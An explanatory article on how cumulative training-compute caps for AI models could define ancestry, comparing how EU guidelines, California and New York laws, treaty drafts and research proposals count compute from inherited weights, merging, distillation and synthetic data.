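# Defining model ancestry for cumulative training-compute caps

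## Why a compute cap needs a definition of ancestry

A training-compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. The argument for a cap is that, with methods held fixed, models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and an inspector can measure computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The simplest cap applies to one training run at a time. But developers often build a new model from an old one, by copying its parameters or training on text it has produced, so part of the computation behind the new model went into its predecessors. A cumulative lineage cap limits the total computation used for a model and its predecessors, so it needs a definition of ancestry to determine which predecessors count.

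### Counting operations

A language model is a large neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the parameters. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. People write these large totals in scientific notation, where 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

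Two estimates cover most cases:

- Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- Running a finished model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens processed.

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that the model performs per parameter for each token. Training needs this forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute, so the total is 6. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formulas count only the active parameters. Both formulas leave out some smaller amounts of compute, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other.

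Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5e11 × 2e13, or 6e25 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens of text with the finished model takes 2 × 5e11 × 1e12, or 1e24 FLOP, a sixtieth as much. If a developer then trains another model on that text, a rule that counts only the compute used to generate it will add almost nothing to the new model's total.

### How one model comes from another

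Pretraining is the first stage and usually a very large one. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Continued pretraining starts from a finished model's weights and continues training the same way on more text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples chosen to suit the model to a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the training that follows pretraining "post-training".

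All of these later stages start from inherited weights, which are parameters copied from an earlier model. Merging also passes on weights, by combining those of two or more trained models into one set, in the simplest case by averaging them. It requires very little computation.

Models can also be linked without any transfer of weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can start from random weights and share no parameters with its teacher. Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced, whether or not the developer wants the new model to imitate that model.

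A lineage is a model and every earlier model that counts as its ancestor under the rule. A model's own compute is the compute used in one training stage, excluding anything inherited. Its lineage total is its own compute plus whatever is added from its ancestors under the rule. Generation compute is the compute used to produce outputs for another model to train on, such as the 1e24 FLOP above.

### Thresholds and caps

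A threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer takes on duties, such as reporting or testing. A cap is an amount above which training is forbidden. The rules now in force in the European Union and some American states set thresholds, so most of the legal language available to someone drafting a cap was written for thresholds.

The names of compute limits don't reliably show which ones are caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls 1e24 FLOP the "Strict Threshold" and 1e22 FLOP the "Monitored Threshold". The Strict Threshold is a cap because training above it is banned, while the Monitored Threshold is a threshold because training above it requires a report and an approval.

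A definition of ancestry that works tolerably for a reporting threshold may be a poor one for a cap, because mistakes do more harm under a cap. If the definition is too broad, a threshold makes some developer file a report about a harmless model, while a cap makes that model illegal, perhaps because of a distant ancestor that its developer never trained and knows little about. If the definition is too narrow, the authority behind a threshold misses a report that it can still demand later, but under a cap, the model that the law was meant to prevent already exists.

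### Three runs that pass and a model that should not

Suppose a law forbids any single training run above 1e26 FLOP. A developer trains model A from scratch with 6e25 FLOP, model B from A's weights with another 6e25, and model C from B's weights with 6e25 more.

| Model | Starts from | Own compute | Lineage total | Per-run cap of 1e26 | Lineage cap of 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random weights | 6e25 | 6e25 | allowed | allowed |
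| B | A's weights | 6e25 | 1.2e26 | allowed | forbidden |
| C | B's weights | 6e25 | 1.8e26 | allowed | forbidden |

Every run passes the per-run cap, but C's cumulative training compute reaches 1.8e26 FLOP. The per-run cap would also allow the developer to go on to train D and E. A lineage cap would have limited B to 4e25 FLOP, and if B had used all of it, no compute would have been left for C.

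A per-run cap places no limit on the total compute across runs, because the developer can choose how to divide the work. This is true even though three short runs may not produce as good a model as one long run of the same total. Also, no physical fact determines where one run ends. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training and resume from them after a hardware failure. A run that halts on Friday and resumes on Monday is plainly one run. If it resumes after six weeks, with new data and a new product name, the answer is less clear, though the arithmetic on the chips may be the same. So even a per-run cap depends on a small rule of descent, implicit in its definition of "run".

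Adding up all the training that one set of weights has received would cover A, B and C, but not a model that starts from random weights and trains on a trillion tokens generated by A. Depending on the rule, that model inherits nothing, the 1e24 FLOP used to generate the tokens, or that 1e24 plus A's entire 6e25 FLOP.

### What the cap is for

Which answer is right depends on what the legislature wants from the cap, and the possible aims pull in different directions.

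If the aim is to limit capability, compute is a proxy for it. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. An ancestor should then count to the extent that it makes its descendant more capable, regardless of its age or whether it contributed weights or text. The total should include a teacher whose outputs save the student a great deal of training, but very little for a model that supplied trivial data. This aim leads to a broad definition, possibly one that counts some ancestors fractionally, and applying it depends on experiments that measure how much capability each link transmits.

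A cap meant to slow the pace of progress needs to count only new compute. Compute that a developer used three years ago adds nothing to this year's effort, and counting it again for each of ten descendants would count the same operations ten times. One can pursue this aim without tracing descent between models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing capacity, that an auditor verify the disclosures, and that companies then shift capacity away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year. Because the limit applies to the company, it matters little which model descends from which. Synthetic data is still tracked, since their sample disclosure separately lists the customer-serving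 compute whose outputs the company later trains on (2% in the example).

The remaining aim is that outsiders can check compliance. This is a large part of why drafters choose compute, which Scher and colleagues call relatively easy to define and measure. A rule loses that advantage if inspectors have to trace every machine-written paragraph in a training set back to the model that wrote it. It is much easier to establish from the developer's own records that weights were copied than to establish where a body of text came from. A narrow definition is therefore easier to check, but a drafter who also wants to limit capability has to give up some of one aim for the other.

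### Caps in published treaty drafts

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China enforce two caps: 1e24 FLOP for any training run and 1e23 FLOP for any post-training run. Article II of their proposal defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the run that first sets the parameters, and post-training is any later run. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training.

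These definitions handle the three-run problem better than a plain per-run cap. If the example is scaled down a hundredfold, A, B and C take 6e23 FLOP each. A is legal. B starts from A's weights, so on the natural reading it is a post-training run, and it uses six times the 1e23 limit for such runs. However, five post-training runs of 1e23 each would bring A's total to 1.1e24, past the main cap, without any run exceeding its own limit. Neither Article II nor Article IV, which sets the training limits, adds successive runs together.

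Other parts of the draft would make such a series hard to carry out. Every run above 1e22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side can refuse. Runs below 1e22 need no approval, but chips and time would still limit the cumulative compute of a small secret project. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to sit in a monitored facility, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24. A developer could try to save time by training copies on several small clusters and averaging the weights, and plain averaging is arguably not a training run under Article II, since it optimizes nothing.

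For models older than the agreement, the draft ignores inherited compute and sets a smaller cap on the training compute anyone may add. The commentary explains that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 1e24 FLOP, and many had publicly released weights, so governments could no longer prevent their use but could prevent large modifications. For example, a developer could lawfully add 1e23 FLOP to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with about 5e24, bringing its total to about 5.1e24, or about five times the main cap. A strict lineage cap of 1e24 would forbid any further training of that model, even a few hours of fine-tuning to make it refuse dangerous requests.

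Neither article mentions distillation, so only the compute for the student's own run counts, not the compute used to train the teacher. This matters because the agreement would let people keep running old models, which could generate training data for new ones. Scher and colleagues do provide an indirect control. Runs above 1e22 may use only techniques on an approved list, the draft's definition of frontier methods includes data generation, and developers must show inspectors all their training data. The coalition's technical body could therefore keep distillation off the list. But the list would only allow or forbid distillation. It would not count the teacher's compute, and it would not apply to runs below 1e22.

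The main provision of an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computational resources. A limit on systems sounds wider than a limit on runs, and it could cover all the compute anyone used to produce a system. But it could also cover only the last run, so a treaty in this form would need to define which compute belongs to a system.

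### The Claude models below 1e26

Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 make the question more pressing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The post responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training.

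The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also argues a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26. A per-run cap at that level would then restrain very little.

It is harder to tell what the figure includes. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that it covers post-training and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 presents it as the compute of a single training run, and reports Kaplan's remark that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still require a lot of compute. Neither account establishes whether the figure includes training a teacher model or generating synthetic data, or whether it would include the earlier pretraining if a Claude model began from inherited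 weights. An auditor should treat the figure as own compute, not as a lineage total.

Kaplan attributes the low numbers to algorithmic progress. To the extent that this is right, no definition of ancestry will keep a fixed cap effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a 1e26 cap would permit capabilities that once took 9e26. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms for this reason.

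Kaplan's data are also evidence against counting only pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, a gain that Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects that laboratories under a limit on pretraining would shift effort to reinforcement learning, and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. This argument is about limits on loss, but it also applies to a compute cap that is more lenient on one training stage than another.

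Inheritance may also explain part of the low figures. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses from the loss curves that Anthropic uses continued pretraining, and that Claude Opus 4.8 may owe something to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. This is an outsider's speculation. Nesov also considers the possibility that another large model, Fable 5.0, took 3e26 FLOP. If a student trained with 8e25 FLOP of its own had learned from a teacher trained with that much compute, it would fall under a per-run cap of 1e26 FLOP, but its lineage total, counting the teacher in full, would be 3.8e26 FLOP.

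## What existing laws and proposals count

No law yet passed in the European Union, California or New York would put that student model's total at 3.8e26 FLOP. All three jurisdictions add up the compute from successive stages of training when a model keeps its predecessor's weights, but none currently adds the compute used to train a teacher model. Their laws set thresholds rather than caps, and several of the reasons officials and their advisers give for leaving compute out would not apply to a cap.

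### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, among other duties. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory opening paragraphs, includes in this total the compute used before deployment on "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". It lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but not merging or distillation.

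Both appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can impose fines from 2 August 2026. The general rule in paragraph 119 is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The next three paragraphs apply this rule to particular techniques.

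Paragraph 121 counts the compute used to train inherited weights, whether the developer starts from one earlier model or merges several. It doesn't make clear how to count the compute of an ancestor that merged models share. For example, if a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model and averages their weights, the base model's training compute could be counted once or twice.

Paragraph 120 counts the forward passes that produced synthetic data, including discarded outputs, provided the data is not public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count, since the developer needed the full set to choose from. The compute used to train the generating model seems to be excluded, because paragraph 120 mentions only forward passes, although the general rule is broad enough for someone to argue otherwise. Paragraph 122 exempts public synthetic data on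 the ground that it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is a sensible concession to auditors, but it applies regardless of who published the data or when, so a developer could generate a dataset, post it online and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it.

Paragraph 122 also exempts "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", but the annex gives no reason. The exemption covers only the teacher's training, so the forward passes a teacher runs to generate private training data for a student still count under paragraph 120. The annex also exempts evaluations, research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

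Paragraphs 121 and 122 conflict when a model inherits weights from another model and is also distilled from it. For example, a developer can delete some of a large model's parameters and then use the original as a teacher to restore the lost performance. Paragraph 121 counts the original's training compute because the new model inherited its weights, while paragraph 122 exempts that compute because the original was a distillation parent. The more natural reading is that distillation adds nothing to the count but does not exempt compute already counted because of inherited weights. A cap that copies these provisions should say so explicitly. Otherwise, developers could add a little distillation to any model that starts from inherited weights and claim the exemption.

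Summaries of the guidelines are not always reliable on this point. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm note from Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute toward a distilled model, which contradicts paragraph 122. It does the same for quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. That treatment is closer to the annex, because a quantised model's weights do come from the original. An auditor should go by the current version of the annex, since the Commission can revise the guidelines and warns that the list of exemptions may change.

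The annex has two counts. The wide one described so far decides whether a model crosses the 1e25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, paragraph 118 counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a provider compares this narrower figure with 1e23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. If a model is trained with 9.5e24 FLOP on private synthetic data that took another 1e24 FLOP to generate, its narrow count is 9.5e24 and its wide count is 1.05e25. The compute used to generate the data therefore puts the model over the systemic-risk threshold.

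Paragraph 123 accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8e24 FLOP might have used 1.04e25, which is over the threshold. Under a cap of 1e26, the same tolerance would let a developer report 8e25 and train to 1.04e26. A cap needs a tighter margin, or a rule that the top of the estimated range must stay below the limit.

The exemption for teacher models was new in July 2025. Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) had set out a preliminary approach that counted the original models' training whenever a developer reused or combined weights. It also counted synthetic data generation, with no exception for public data. Providers that bought data, or generated it with someone else's model, could use reasonable estimates. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for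 AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, say the draft counts teacher models used for distillation, but the draft mentions neither distillation nor teachers. The claim may come from a phrase about activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", for which the draft's own example is synthetic data. The Commission therefore did not mention teacher models in April and expressly exempted them in July, so the April text is not a precedent for counting them.

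### The two-question test

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose a more general rule. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as members of a pool of outside experts who also advised on the guidelines. It does not represent the Commission's position. They expect any list of named techniques to go out of date quickly, so they would count an operation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

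1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

Ordinary training meets the first condition. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second is needed. Searching for each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as training on that move, so a count limited to parameter updates would miss nearly all of the compute. The search counts because the positions it produced were valuable mainly to that program at that stage of its training.

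Reusable synthetic data fails both tests. A developer can store machine-written text, sell it and train unrelated models on it, and Erben and colleagues compare it to a human-written dataset, whose production nobody counts. They would leave out both the generation compute and the compute that trained the generator, partly for practical reasons. An inspector can't easily tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text, let alone which model wrote it, and the buyer of a dataset may not know how many samples were rejected for each one kept. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for training chatbots, drew on 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute.

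This exclusion conflicts with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge the tension. The Commission followed the recital for private data and came close to the study's position for public data, so a provider in the EU cannot rely on the study to exclude compute used to generate private data. Under the recital, whether compute counts depends on its purpose, while under the study's approach it depends on whether the product could serve another model equally well. The recital's test is a better fit for a cap meant to limit capability, because a model learns just as much from a dataset that other models could also use.

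Distillation fits the test poorly. Erben and colleagues put it under the second question when the teacher provides "soft labels", its probabilities for every possible next token instead of a single chosen one. They count the forward passes of a teacher with fixed weights but not its training, and when two models train each other, they count the training of both. But a fixed teacher's probabilities depend on the student's state only when the teacher is responding to something the student wrote. On a fixed text, they are the same for any student, so a developer could store and reuse them. Read strictly, the test would count the teacher's forward passes only when it responds to the student's writing, although the study's own list includes both cases.

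The annex leaves open how to count compute for merged models. The study counts the compute behind a shared base model once and adds each model's further training. When a new model is assembled from several existing ones, such as a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token to only some of its component networks), the study counts only the component with the most compute. Ten models trained with 1e25 FLOP each would therefore contribute 1e25 FLOP, rather than their total of 1e26. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could hide compute this way and would reconsider if evidence of it appeared, but someone drafting a cap may not want to wait for that evidence.

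They also say that operations that together make up less than 20% of the total need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten, so an error that turns 2e25 into 4e25 hardly matters. This is reasonable for their purpose of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Under a cap, however, a developer that declared 1e26 FLOP and left out a fifth of its compute would have used 1.25e26.

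### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 1e26 operations. These developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million a year have heavier duties. The operation count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

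The statute sets a short lineage rule for inherited weights. Continued pretraining isn't on its list but fits easily under "other material modifications", which the statute does not define. Merging might fit there too, though the reference to a single preceding model suggests that the drafters did not have merges in mind. Training a student model from random weights does not modify an earlier model, so the wording does not cover the teacher's compute or the compute used to generate synthetic data. The word "include" leaves a regulator some room to count more, but a developer would have a strong argument that the teacher's operations did not train the student.

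The words "the developer applies" create a problem when several companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6e25 FLOP, a second adds 3e25 of continued pretraining, and a third adds another 3e25, for a total of 1.2e26. On a literal reading, the third company counts only the original run and its own modifications, which total 9e25, and omits the second company's 3e25.

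SB 53 places duties on frontier developers, whom it defines by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train a model. A company that takes someone else's model past the threshold with a modest amount of further training may therefore have produced a frontier model without clearly becoming a frontier developer. A cap with the same wording could leave a model above the limit with nobody in breach, so the prohibition should apply to training a model past the permitted total, whoever did the earlier training.

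SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can know before training that the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria make it harder to extend the definitions to teacher models and data, since that would require tracing where training material came from.

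New York at first took a different approach to distillation. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law-firm summary of the RAISE Act bill, describes two ways for a model to count as a frontier model. Either it took more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or it was made "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains that distillation here meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition also covered much training on synthetic data.

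Under the provision, a student model inherited its teacher's status rather than having the teacher's compute added to its own, and the $5 million condition filtered out small projects. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 1e25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so $5 million would buy about 7e24 FLOP. They also note that compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so after three years the same sum would buy about two and a half times as much. Read literally, the definition also made a distilled model that met the cost condition a frontier model itself, so a student distilled from it could become one too.

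A status rule like this removes the need to estimate the teacher's training compute once someone has established that it exceeds the threshold. But the rule would do little under a cap set at the same level. A teacher trained with 9e25 FLOP is not a frontier model, so the rule would not cover its students, and a cap of 1e26 would forbid anyone to train a new teacher above that level. The rule would then cover only students of models that predated the cap, came from outside its jurisdiction, or were trained illegally.

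New York dropped the provision in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the dollar threshold for models and the distillation route, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the changes could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. Enforcement of New York's law begins in January 2027. Neither account gives a technical reason for dropping distillation, so the change is weak evidence that legislators had concluded distilled models matter less. New York's law, like California's, now doesn't address teacher models.

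### Counting everything upstream

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published the first public guidance on these questions in 2024, in a brief on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues use the brief as a baseline with industry support, but find that it needs additions to cover "cumulative" compute. Casper and colleagues agree with its exclusion of open resources but object that it allows a "distillation loophole", in which a developer cheaply trains a model on a teacher model's outputs without counting the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million omits the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from which it partly learned.

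Their own principle is to count all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system, including data curation, discarded branches of training and the training of teacher models. They define the developer to include companies in a formal partnership, so that partners cannot stay below a limit by dividing a model's development between them. Purchased compute also counts, so a developer that pays to query another company's closed model has to estimate the operations behind those queries. The compute that trained the other company's model appears not to count, because the principle covers only the developer's own activities, purchases and partnerships. A teacher therefore adds much more to the total if the developer trained it than if the developer paid to query it, though the student may learn the same things either way.

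Casper and colleagues make an exception for open resources that others have already released. The origins of such models and data are often poorly recorded, and because anyone can use them, they set a minimum level of capability that takes no effort to reach. The exception would not necessarily cover resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the new model. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and leave its training compute out of the company's total. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

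The exemption makes sense for a reporting threshold, because a regulator learns little from a report about capability that everybody already has. That rationale does not extend to a cap on total capability. If a developer takes an open model trained with 9e25 FLOP and adds 9e25 of its own, the resulting model has 1.8e26 FLOP of training, and the open model's compute contributes as much to its capability as the developer's. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want separate rules for open models that have already passed a threshold, but they leave the design of those rules to others.

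They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer justifies the claim in an itemised report that regulators can audit. Under a lineage cap, this exemption would let developers fine-tune an old model for safety even if it is already above the limit. Erben and colleagues advise against exemptions based on purpose, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. A small fixed allowance for further training of old models would avoid the need to judge purpose, though developers could also use it to improve capabilities.

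### The rulebooks side by side

In the table, "counts" means the rule adds the compute to the new model's total. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets caps, and the other laws and proposals concern thresholds.

| Rulebook | Starting from earlier weights | Continued pretraining | Merging | Distillation from a teacher | Training on another model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Ancestor's training counts | Counts | Training of all merged models counts | Teacher's training exempt; generating private data counts | Generation counts unless the data is public |
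| EU consultation draft, April 2025 | Ancestor's training counts | Counts | Training of all combined models counts | Not mentioned | Generation counts, with estimates allowed |
| Joint Research Centre study, 2025 | Ancestor's training counts; only the largest if there are several | Counts | Shared base counts once, plus each model's further training | Teacher's forward passes count, its training does not | Nothing counts if the data is reusable |
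| California SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Original training run counts | Counts if the developer applies it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No compute added; student covered if its teacher is a frontier model and it cost over $5 million | Same rule, if the student is smaller than the generator and similarly capable |
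| All-upstream principle, 2025 | Counts, unless others released the weights openly | Counts | Counts, with the same exception | Training of the developer's own teacher counts | Generation counts, and so does training the developer's own generator; open data exempt |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Not added, but a lower cap applies to new training | Counts, one run at a time | Arguably not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

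The rules agree most when one model starts from another's weights. In the earlier example, model B started from A's weights, and each model took 6e25 FLOP to train. If one developer trained both, the total is 1.2e26 FLOP under the EU guidelines, the Joint Research Centre study, the current American laws and the all-upstream principle. A lineage cap of 1e26 FLOP that used any of these definitions would forbid B. If B's developer had instead downloaded A from a company that released it openly, the all-upstream principle would count only 6e25 FLOP, and a cap using that principle would allow B.

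In the earlier example, a model starts from random weights and trains on a trillion tokens that A generated using 1e24 FLOP. If the model's own training uses 6e25 FLOP, its total is 6e25 under the study and the American laws, and 6.1e25 under the EU guidelines when the data is private. The original RAISE Act wouldn't have covered it either, because A is below 1e26 FLOP and so was not a frontier model. Only the all-upstream principle adds A's training compute, which brings the total to 1.21e26 and puts the model over the cap.

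Threshold laws can tolerate this divergence partly because compute is not always their only test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below 1e25. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they argue that the compute count need not be perfect. If a student model becomes dangerous by learning from a teacher whose compute was not counted, the Commission can still bring it under the rules after testing it. A cap cannot rely on later designation because the model would already have been trained.

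## Adding up a lineage and deciding where it stops

Under a cap, a developer and an inspector have to arrive at the same lineage total before training begins. They must agree on which models belong to the lineage, how to add up the training compute, and where they may stop tracing.

### The family as a graph

A lineage can be drawn as a graph in which each training stage is a node labeled with its own compute, and each model-generated dataset is a node labeled with the compute used to generate it. An arrow runs from each node to every later node that used its product. Each arrow has a weight from 0 to 1, which is the share of the earlier node's compute that the rule passes on to the later one. Arrows only point forward in time, so no model can be its own ancestor.

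Most disagreements between the rulebooks are about these weights. When a student trains on private text from a teacher, the EU guidelines put a weight of 1 on the arrow from the dataset to the student and 0 on the arrow from the teacher's training to the dataset. Casper and colleagues would put 1 on both arrows if the student's developer also trained the teacher.

A developer with good records can estimate the compute for each model in a lineage. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the EU's hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds of training and the fraction of peak speed achieved. The larger model comes to 4.6e23 FLOP across all its training stages. A predecessor, Snowdon-1.0-Large, is listed separately at 5.1e20, about 0.1% as much. These estimates depend heavily on the fraction of peak speed used. For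 the large model, the developers used the fractions they had measured on the small one, which gave about 2.2 times as much compute as assuming a flat 30%. A law that sets a cap therefore has to specify how compute is calculated.

Outsiders have a harder time adding up a lineage's compute. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, charts its training compute against that of its rivals, but the figures cover different training stages for different models. The figure for MiniCPM5 2B covers one trillion tokens of mid-training and leaves out pretraining. Anyone who entered it in a lineage graph as a total would be recording only one node's own compute.

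### Three sums

The most literal method is recursive and adds the model's own compute to each parent's lineage total multiplied by the weight on that parent's arrow. An alternative adds each distinct ancestor's own compute once, however many routes lead to it. A more lenient method adds only the largest parent's total.

Suppose a base model takes 10 units of compute to train. A developer trains two branches from its weights, using 2 and 3 units, and merges them with negligible extra compute. If every arrow has a weight of 1, the branches have totals of 12 and 13. Adding the parents' totals recursively gives the merged model 25, because the base is counted once through each branch. Counting each ancestor only once gives 10 + 2 + 3, or 15, which is the compute actually used. Taking only the larger parent's total gives 13.

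| Family | Every parent's total | Each ancestor once | Largest parent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in a row, 6 units each | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Base of 10, branches of 2 and 3, merged | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| Base of 10, then five rounds of training two 1-unit branches and merging them | 382 | 20 | 15 |
| Two unrelated models of 10, combined | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In a simple chain, the choice of method makes no difference. Once branches rejoin, the recursive total roughly doubles with every round. The family in the third row would exceed a cap of 100 units in its fourth round, after using only 18 units. The largest-parent sum undercounts instead, since a developer can add any number of equally large parents without raising the total. Erben and colleagues suggest this sum only for models assembled from several existing ones.

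Counting each ancestor once is the best default for a cap, and Erben and colleagues treat the shared base of merged models this way. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) instead gives every model a "footprint", all the FLOP that went into it since its weights were random. When several models form one, the new model's footprint is the sum of theirs, even if they share a base, so the merged model's footprint is 25.

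Counting each ancestor once requires more detailed records. A company that merges two models bought from others, with totals of 12 and 13, can't calculate the combined total of 15 unless it knows which ancestors each figure includes and how much compute each ancestor used. Each model therefore has to come with a list of its ancestors and their own compute. If the list is missing, the recursive sum is a reasonable fallback, because it may overcount but never undercounts.

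### When the routes have different weights

A shared ancestor can also be linked to a new model by paths of different weight. Suppose the rule gives teachers a weight of 0.5, and a new model takes 1 unit of compute to train, starts from the parameters of the 2-unit branch, and uses the 3-unit branch as a teacher. The base is then linked to the new model at full weight through the copied parameters and at half weight through the teacher. It should count once, at full weight. The total is 1 + 10 + 2 + 1.5, or 14.5, whereas recursion would give 19.5.

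The answer is less obvious if the new model starts from random weights and both branches are teachers. If only the strongest route counts, the base has a weight of 0.5 and the total is 8.5. If the routes are added, up to a limit of 1, the base counts in full and the total is 13.5. Adding makes sense if the teachers pass on different parts of what the base learned, and using only the strongest route makes sense if they pass on the same things. But under the adding rule, a developer could double the base's counted contribution by making a trivial copy of a single teacher and using both copies. The strongest-route rule doesn't have this problem, so it seems the safer choice until someone measures how much the teachers' contributions overlap.

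Weights below 1 also let a developer launder compute by adding a model between teacher and student. Suppose training a teacher used 80 units of compute, training its student uses 5, and the link between them has a weight of 0.5, so the student's total is 45. If the developer puts a 5-unit model in between, with the same weight on each link, multiplying the weights along the route counts only a quarter of the teacher's compute and half of the middle model's. The student's total falls to 27.5. Using the lowest weight on the route instead of the product gives 47.5, so the extra model no longer lowers the total.

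### The compute-graph proposal

The broadest published rule of descent appears in David A. Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* (2023), a short forum post. The Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* index lists Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, as the author, and links from other posts place it in July 2023. The post is about the risk of an accident while a model is still in training.

Dalrymple proposes two limits on "compute graph size" without specifying the figures. Above the "Frontier threshold", state or international inspectors must oversee the run. The inspectors must have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They get a fixed fraction of the run's compute for testing and can pause the run, subject to appeal. Above the "Horizon threshold", the run is forbidden by default, which makes this threshold a cap. An exception needs a supermajority of an expert board and the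 unanimous consent of the countries involved. Developers could test models below the Frontier threshold after training, as long as they did so before the outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

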